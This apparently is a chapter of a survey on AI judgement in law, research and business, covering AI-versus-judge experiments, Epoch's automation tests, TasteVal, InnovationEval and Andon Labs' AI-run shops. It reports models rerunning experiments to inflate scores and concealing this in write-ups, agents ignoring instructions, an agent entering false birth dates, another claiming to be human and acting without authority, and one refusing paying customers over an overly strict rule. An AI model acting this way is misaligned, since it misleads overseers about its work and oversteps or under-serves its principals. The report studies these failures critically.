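*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by November 26. These are overall scores, so the rise could have come entirely from fields other than finance and law. By default, a finance or legal answer on GDPx gets full marks or nothing. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking with partial credit, which is more informative for these two fields because, when every model scores zero,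 a nearly correct answer looks the same as a useless one.

### What a partner adds

Most of these tasks are junior work, although many of the people who wrote them were senior. APEX-Agents describes its banking tasks as the work of analysts, the lowest rank in an investment bank, and BankerToolBench covers what junior bankers do. In the original APEX-Agents, strategy recommendations made up only five of the 160 consulting tasks, and litigation strategy only eight of the 160 law tasks. Most of the rest were calculations, research and document reviews.

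In the oil pollution task, someone had already decided that the client needed to know its maximum liability under one statute. A partner might first ask whether that cap applies, because the statute removes it if gross negligence caused the spill. If there were signs of gross negligence, a memo that stated the cap correctly could still leave the client unprepared for a much larger claim.

The best advice also depends on the client. A shipowner who is short of cash may want to settle quickly, while one with fifty other ships may prefer to fight because settling could encourage more claims. An AI agent can learn some of this from emails, but a partner who has worked with the owner for ten years may know things nobody has written down, such as how the owner reacts to risk.

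Partners also decide what to leave out of their advice. A client about to buy a company may need three figures and one warning from 200 pages of analysis. The partner has to judge which risks could change the client's mind and which would only distract. Graders can use a rubric to check that a memo includes a particular warning, but it is much harder to write a rubric for judging whether the partner was right to leave something out.

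Benchmarks contain little of this work, largely because it is hard to mark. Bennett and colleagues audited their tasks to make sure each had one correct answer, which makes the scores fairer but removes the cases in which two good partners would disagree.

Most of a partner's job takes place outside such tasks. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers with an average of 10.8 years' experience. The respondents spent only 47% of their time on the core activities that informed the benchmark, and the rest on things like meetings, messages and administration. Within their core work, consultants spent about a tenth of the time in contact with clients and 8% reviewing colleagues' work. Passing every task in APEX-Agents would not show how well an agent handles a worried client or a weak junior colleague.

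The few tests of more senior work suggest that models are worse at it. The data company micro1 tested three spring 2026 models on finance tasks. They scored 70–80% on treasury and operational work but were unreliable on capital allocation, which means deciding where a company should invest. This is weak evidence about the size of the gap today, because it comes from a vendor's own test and newer models have since overtaken the three it used.

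RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation, also involves some senior judgement. The agent edits a contract over several rounds and, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, is marked partly on commercial priorities and negotiating judgement. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the best average score in late November, at 49.5%. Without a score for experienced negotiators, it is hard to tell how far that is from good human work.

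### The same cases before judges and language models

Researchers can compare AI with judges more directly, by giving a model and a group of judges the same case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal. The appeal was based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

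The experiment used four versions of the case, varying whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A judge who strictly followed the law would consider the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

Posner and Saran gave these versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, while the portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had done the same exercise decided more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran also tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

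They later repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism*. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, 61 federal judges had decided a case about a passenger injured in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule gives a definite instruction, such as "apply the law of the state where the accident happened", while a standard, such as "apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case", leaves more room for interpretation.

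GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges made errors under both. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 can apply the law consistently to a case like this. But each experiment used only variations of one case, so the results are much weaker evidence than the same number of correct answers to different disputes would be.

### Is strict rule-following better judging?

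Legal scholars call strict rule-following "formalist" and contrast it with a "realist" approach, in which considerations such as fairness or sympathy also influence decisions. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* uses this distinction to describe Posner's experiments. By formalist standards, the models did better than the judges.

There are good reasons to want formalist judges. People can plan more easily when they know how courts will apply the law, and similar cases get similar results. A judge who responds to sympathy may instead favour the defendant with the more skilful lawyer. In the war crimes appeal, a likeable defendant seems to deserve no better chance of winning than an unpleasant one with the same legal arguments.

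Posner and Saran nevertheless defend the human judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote their argument that judges can "depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". Legislators cannot foresee every case, so a generally sensible rule will sometimes produce a result they would have hated. A *Washington Post* column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the results may show both the judges' fallibility and their wisdom.

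The experiments cannot settle this dispute, because they varied how sympathetic people seemed, and sympathy is an unreliable sign that a rule has gone wrong. A better experiment would include some cases in which the rule leads to an absurd result and others that differ only in how sympathetic the defendant seems. A wise judge would depart from the rule only in the absurd cases. A judge who was merely easy to sway would also depart from it for sympathetic defendants, and a strict formalist would follow it in every case.

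*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises a different objection to AI judging, in response to lawyers and scholars who think language models are already good enough to help judges interpret the law in real cases. It argues that the models' interpretations are too unstable to rely on, and that a persuasive explanation is poor evidence of a correct reading. This is compatible with GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident, because applying a known rule is easier than deciding what an ambiguous phrase in a contract means. Judges are most useful in ambiguous cases, since parties can often settle clear ones without them.

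Companies face the same choice between rules and exceptions. Employees generally want their firm to apply expense rules equally, so a formalist AI could improve on a manager with favourites. But most good managers would give a refund to a customer of twenty years who missed the deadline by three days because of a death in the family. An AI that behaved as GPT-4o did in the appeal would refuse unless the policy already allowed for such cases, so a senior person would still have to anticipate the exceptions or review the refusals.

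## Research work: an institute's own jobs and the choice of experiments

Researchers have to decide what to try next, what a result means and when to give up on an idea. Managers face much the same decisions when they choose which product to develop or which project to stop. Two tests of how well AI makes such decisions, both from October 2026, had very different results. Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and no result was good enough to accept without revision. On TasteVal, a benchmark of AI research, a model chose experiments more than twice as efficiently as the best human experts who tried the same problems.

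### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first attempt to use AI for the institute's own work. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, picked three tasks that people there had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it.

One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code made a site that worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Another was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had all the data, and Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in total. The result still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The last task was to copy an article from Google Docs to Epoch's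 website and the newsletter service Substack, which usually takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor was over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

All three attempts failed, although Ho expected AI to succeed at tasks like these by the end of the decade.

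In October, Epoch published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five categories: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

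Epoch marked the work against rubrics based on the standard it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. This standard is probably lower than the judgement of someone with ten years in the field, since Epoch expects its junior staff to meet it too.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each. If an employee had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes every time. The models did better at coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. That counts against the claim that good judgement will be widely available, at least for now.

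Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November, and still none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. The two assessments are compatible, because a single gap can make otherwise expert work unusable.

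### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

The models may have scored their 65% mostly on the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues give an example from research design, where models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn one into a workable experiment. Suppose a rubric gives one mark for a good question and one for a study that would answer it. A model that produces only the question would get half the marks without giving Epoch a study.

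A partly correct draft also saves a smaller share of the work than the share of requirements it meets. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours to write. An AI draft meets 13 of the 20 requirements, but the researcher doesn't know which 13, so they have to check all 20. If checking takes three hours and repairs take five, the draft saves two hours, or 20% of the work. If one of the seven failures is in the study's design, the researcher may have to redo everything that depended on it, and then the draft saves nothing.

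For this reason, Hong and colleagues expect the economic benefit to come in jumps. If a model improves from 65% to 90% on a task, a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, but a model that reaches the full standard can take over the task. Epoch already partly automates one task, making basic charts, in its daily work. It removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

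Removing the chart task makes the score harder to interpret, because if every task that a model masters is dropped, the average covers only work that AI cannot yet do. If all tasks counted equally, adding back a twelfth task with a perfect score would raise the average only to about 68%. But if Epoch kept removing mastered tasks, the average could stay near 65% for years while the staff did less and less of the original work themselves.

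Even if an AI mastered all of these tasks, it could not do all of Ho's job. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance, and an AI may soon write better ones. The host would then be most useful during the conversation, understanding unexpected answers and asking the follow-up questions listeners would want. Ho expects many such shifts, and warns that people who define a job as a list of tasks will predict its automation too early.

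### A flawed experiment and a cluttered chart

Two of the failures show what the missing 35% can contain. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, to test other AI models. It had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce while working on a question, and it set this too low. In 22% of the runs, the model under test reached the limit before giving any answer. Astra then presented these unanswered runs as a key finding about what the models could do.

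A mistake like this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose model A always finishes and answers 60% of questions correctly. Model B gets 75% right when it finishes, but the limit cuts it off in 22% of runs, so its score is 0.78 × 75%, or 58.5%. The better model therefore ranks second. A reader might not notice, because every number in the write-up could be accurate. Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment is a simple fix, but someone first has to see the many blank answers and suspect the experiment before the models.

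The other failure was in graphic design. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 an assignment and many examples of Epoch's house style, but the model crammed so much information into the graph that it communicated very little. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart. The examples were probably less helpful than they look, because a finished chart doesn't show what the designer considered and left out. People learn what to leave out partly from colleagues who ask why something is there.

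### How TasteVal separates choosing from doing

When an AI fails at a research project, it is often unclear whether it chose a bad experiment or wrote bad code for a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built the *TasteVal* benchmark to separate the two. They define "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem and tests how well the AI designs experiments and interprets the results.

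It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model on, or making a model behave well when someone writes prompts to trick it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot train on them. An imaginary example is choosing web pages so that a small language model trained on them predicts new text as well as possible.

The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and never writes the code for them. For example, the Researcher might propose removing near-duplicate pages, training on the rest and comparing the result with a run on all the pages. An AI model called the Coder then writes the program, runs it and reports the results. If removing duplicates helped, the Researcher might next ask for a filter that drops badly written pages. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether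 the Researcher is human. Two other AI models, one for each direction, check the messages for breaches of the rules.

Each proposed solution gets one score on a validation set, which the Researcher sees, and another on a hidden test set, which determines the result. This prevents the Researcher from choosing a solution because it happens to suit the test data. The run ends when experiments have used a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

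For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All had research experience directly related to their task, though not necessarily ten years of it. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. They then worked with the same Coder and limits as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

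### Computing the 2.3

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much computing time it takes to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end level, so they compare them at *s*, the final score of the weaker one:

multiplier = (expert's computing time to reach *s*) / (model's computing time to reach *s*)

The weaker attempt counts as having used its full 40 hours. If an expert finishes with 70 points and the model passes 70 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with 60 points and the expert passed 60 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

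Each model attempts each task six times. A geometric mean combines the results, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another scores 1. An ordinary average would give 2.1 and make the model look twice as efficient as the expert.

Under this measure, a model gets no credit for exceeding the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5, then multiply the result by Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts. If Opus 5 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5, the newer model would score 2.25. The headline figure is therefore partly an indirect comparison with the experts.

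Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, a multiplier of 2.3. With only eight tasks the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Even the low end would put the model slightly ahead of the experts. Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes the possibility that it was worse than they were. (Both models refused to do one of the tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data.)

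The comparison favours the experts, because it sets the models' average over six attempts against the best of about three people. On average, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In this narrow setting, an AI matched or beat experienced professionals at a form of judgement.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The models have therefore become much quicker at reaching the experts' results, without a similar jump in how far they exceed them. The gain in speed matters more to a company that needs a decent answer quickly than to one that wants something its competitors have not found, for which the quality of the final result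 matters more.

### Inventing a training method

In the same month, Epoch ran a harder test of research ability called InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours on AI chips, 75 times the allowance in TasteVal.

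On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from work outside the scope of the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they think Sol achieved even this by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the method's true level on average, so a useless method can appear to work. The models' transcripts show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of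 the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated the originality of their methods.

A manager who read only the write-ups would have concluded that both projects had succeeded. Owen and Bye had to check each result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the research.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so for them the test was closer to remembering a method than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it by name. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO, which works, but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model still fell short of the original result. Carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult too, so the low scores of Sol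 and Fable 5 don't measure only their judgement about what to try.

SDPO is also a very high standard for a single project, because it worked well enough to publish and most ideas that researchers try do not. A capable human researcher with the same starting point and 3,000 hours might well have failed to find it too. The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a substantial new method on demand, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical senior researcher. The misleading write-ups are a clearer failing, because a senior researcher who did the same would lose colleagues' trust.

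### Papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question and left nearly everything else to them. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional credit for AI chips, and full internet access to write its own paper. The researchers who had spent months on the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

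The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The best mark either paper received was 3 out of 4 for originality, and the reviewers were much harsher about whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

The main problem was how the agents tested their ideas, rather than a lack of good ones. They proposed directions very close to those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and concluded that the ideas did not work. Small tests often miss real effects. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. A standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about 11% of the time with 100 examples for each method, but about 90% of the time with 2,000 for each. The agents reported their failures to find an effect as substantive findings, though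 they had more than half of the $3,000 left.

The agents judged poorly both when to give up and when to persist. Each abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, then stayed with a weaker approach for the rest of the project. They also ignored instructions on exploration time and paper length, so neither paper met the conference's formal requirements.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get feedback from AI reviewers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents usually responded by adding a caveat to the text. An experienced researcher would more often have seen that rewording couldn't fix the study, and run a better one.

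Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would remove some of that bias, but at a conference like NeurIPS it is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. An AI-written paper passed the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, one of three that its developers had submitted.

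Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Nearly all the failures recurred, so a badly designed scaffold probably does not explain them. Much stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

### Measurable choices and mistaken set-ups

Newer models explain part of the difference between these results, since Opus 5.5 came out after the models that Kirgis and colleagues used. They cannot explain all of it, because Fable 5.1 did about as well as the experts or better on TasteVal but also drew the cluttered chart and abandoned a training method that works. Most of the difference must come from the tasks being tested.

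| Test | What the AI receives | How its work is judged | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, data and a score to raise | A program computes the score | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| InnovationEval, models new to SDPO | A baseline method and a score to beat | Researchers check the score and how the model got it | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | The original authors review a paper | 2 out of 6 |
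| Epoch Automation Reports, October | An assignment and a new employee's context | Epoch applies its standard for staff | 65%, with no acceptable work |

The tasks in TasteVal are easy to verify and give quick feedback, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. A poor choice of experiment leads to a low score within hours, and the Researcher can try something else. A great deal of human judgement also goes into making sure that each task makes sense and that its score measures the right thing before the Researcher starts. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task, then searched for ways to cheat and had a person attempt it.

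Nobody had done this for Astra's pilot experiment. Astra set the token budget too low, but no score dropped as a result, and the blank answers looked like data. Choosing well among options with measurable results is a different skill from noticing that the question or the set-up is wrong. TasteVal is fairly strong evidence that the best models have the first skill, but the other three tests suggest that they are still unreliable at the second. *rTaste* (2026) makes a similar distinction between its own method, in which agents read a paper and decide for themselves what to test, and TasteVal's, in which they are given the problem.

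A clear score makes it easier for a model to learn from its mistakes, but some problems are still too hard for it. The models did badly on InnovationEval even though it had a clear score. The strategy game Slay the Spire, in which a player makes a long series of choices under fixed rules, also has one. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

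AI models sometimes fail to act on problems they have noticed or been told about. The models in InnovationEval recognised that their reruns would inflate the results, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had reviews that listed their mistakes, but both carried on. A company could partly compensate by giving a person, or a separate AI, the power to stop a project and make the agent start again. That would take much less of a senior employee's time than doing the research, but it would still require their judgement, unless AI reviewers became good at deciding which faults are fatal.

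An online shop that lets an AI set its prices could run into the same problem. Suppose it sells 100 lamps a day at $20 and would sell 95 at $24, raising its daily revenue from $2,000 to $2,280. An AI could probably discover this with fewer trials than a marketing director would need. But suppose a fault in the payment page loses a fifth of the orders at the new price. The shop then sells only 76 lamps, revenue falls to $1,824, and the AI concludes that customers find $24 too expensive and returns to $20. That choice would be correct given the numbers it had, but the shop would lose $280 a day until someone found the fault by placing a test order at the higher price.

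## Running a business: a vending machine, a shop, a café and fifteen online start-ups

Running a business takes both of the skills that the research tests separated. The owner has to choose among options with measurable results, such as two prices for a lamp, and notice when the figures are misleading. The outcome is also easier to score than a research paper, because it can be read from the bank balance without a rubric.

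Since 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, has handed real businesses to AI agents. It wants to find out when AI systems will be able to acquire real-world resources by themselves, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of one of its posts. A company could use that ability to cut its costs, but an AI with aims of its own could use it to pay for things its owners never approved. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. A shop and a café that agents have run since April 2026 were still losing money that autumn. All 15 online businesses that three of the newest models launched at the end of November also lost money.

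### Project Vend

The first of these businesses was a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, a single agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop, while people stacked the shelves. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company leaves every business decision in its vending businesses to the agents, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use.

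Claudius lost money. It gave discounts indiscriminately, and Anthropic's employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Without that figure, an agent might sell a $60 cube for $50 without realising it had lost money, which would be more a fault of its tools than of its judgement. Claudius could also browse suppliers' websites, set itself reminders, and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a simple requirement to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the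 business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Some of that improvement may have come from better prompts, or from customers who had grown tired of asking. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. A full refund loses the shop four times as much revenue as a 25% discount on the same item.

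Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive, an agent called Cash. Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one progress report, Cash wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 target, when the revenue in the same message left it $12,350.80 short. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, a weakness that the Remote Labor Index's automated grader also seems to have had. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job.

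The remaining mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. For example, an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds for $260, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Few human shopkeepers would know that law, but many would have wondered why an engineer at an AI company wanted to lock in the price of onions.

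Claudius was also credulous. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer, for less than California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. Claudius had the tools it needed in these cases. Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

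Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited the same weakness in their newsroom's machine. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson considered running a vending machine a nearly solved problem. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," Petersson told Fortune (2026). Andon Labs has since begun to offer its platform for autonomous businesses to outsiders, so it benefits if people believe this. The machines also operated in unusually easy conditions, with little competition, a small range of goods and customers who mostly worked for AI companies. Still, an agent that lost money on nearly everything in early 2025 was making a profit by the end of the year, and much of the improvement came from cheap changes to its tools and instructions.

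### The Stockholm café

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, managed Andon Café with a budget of $21,000. Mona hired the baristas, sent them instructions on Slack and ordered the supplies. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

The AI handled the café's set-up well. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But within about four weeks of opening in mid-April 2026, it had spent more than $16,000 of its budget and made only $5,700 in sales. Setting up was expensive, so these early figures overstate the running losses.

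Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When earlier orders dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had them in view and could order the same things again.

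One way to separate a failure of memory from a failure of judgement is to give the agent the missing fact and see whether it still chooses badly. Something close to such a test occurred when Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, according to Willison (2026). When the staff explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. A longer memory would not have prevented the tomato order, because Mona had correctly identified the problem but chosen a bad solution. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

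The café still does not make a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Sales in the first four weeks averaged roughly $200 a day. Ten sales at $10 each would bring in $100, so revenue has probably fallen by at least half since the spring, perhaps because many early customers came out of curiosity. More careful ordering would reduce the waste, but the café now mainly needs more customers.

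### A shop manager that forgot its own rules

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, also opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and one instruction, to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

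Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training, and it told the employee not to worry too much about being late, according to the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026). Andon Labs' staff eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a written warning and recommended dismissal only after more prompting. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

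In this case, people judged that a decision was needed, although Fortune had reported in June that such businesses ran "without a single human decision-maker". Recognising that need is often the hardest part of dealing with a poor employee. Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

Forgetting the policy explains the months of delay, but Luna had the policy in view when it proposed only a written warning. That may have been indecisive, or it may have been fair, since a manager who has told someone not to worry about lateness should arguably give them a formal warning before dismissing them. The later recommendation to dismiss is even harder to interpret. By asking again, the staff hinted that the first answer was wrong, and a model trained to be helpful may have given them the answer they seemed to want.

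In September 2026, the shop was still losing money, though Schäfer found in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that its employees were content. Slashdot linked to an account by a local reporter who visited and found no customers and nothing useful on sale. When KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered the shop on December 2, the tablet on its counter listed the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna.

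The losses are a partly unfair measure of Luna's judgement. Andon Labs signed the lease, and according to technews, high rent and staff costs are a large part of why both the shop and the café lose money. An experienced retailer might also have lost money on the same premises. But Luna chose the books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise, and choosing what to sell is a shop's most important decision.

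### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Online businesses don't need premises or café staff. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes businesses that launched on November 30 and were run by AI agents for 77 hours without human help. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create other agents to help. The businesses were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

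All 15 start-ups lost money. The totals and averages below combine Andon Labs' results for the individual businesses, and the revenue figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It spent only $65 per business on advertising and made 21 requests for human help. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, which had some basis because the law does not let an AI sign a binding document. Its reading of the delivery rule was harder to defend, as it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available within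 the 24 hours.

Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily. If each loss is spending minus revenue, its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in 41 cents for every dollar spent. One of them, Rescheck Desk, prepared reports on energy rules for builders who needed permits. It made four sales totalling $316 and lost $134, so each sale brought in $79 and cost about $113. Same Day Funeral Programs charged more, about $169 a sale, but made only two sales and lost $503, half of Fable 5.2's total loss.

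Neon worked more independently than the other models and finished tasks that they passed to a human. It also promised customers things it did not have and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to invent a birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". A company could lose its bank account over a false declaration, so Neon's independence was less valuable than it seemed.

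The ranking rewards caution too much to be a good measure of business judgement. An agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. A founder who spent $450 on Rescheck Desk and learned that builders will pay $79 for such a report might reasonably consider the money well spent, even though the scoring counted it as a loss. The next $450 could go on better advertising for a service with known demand.

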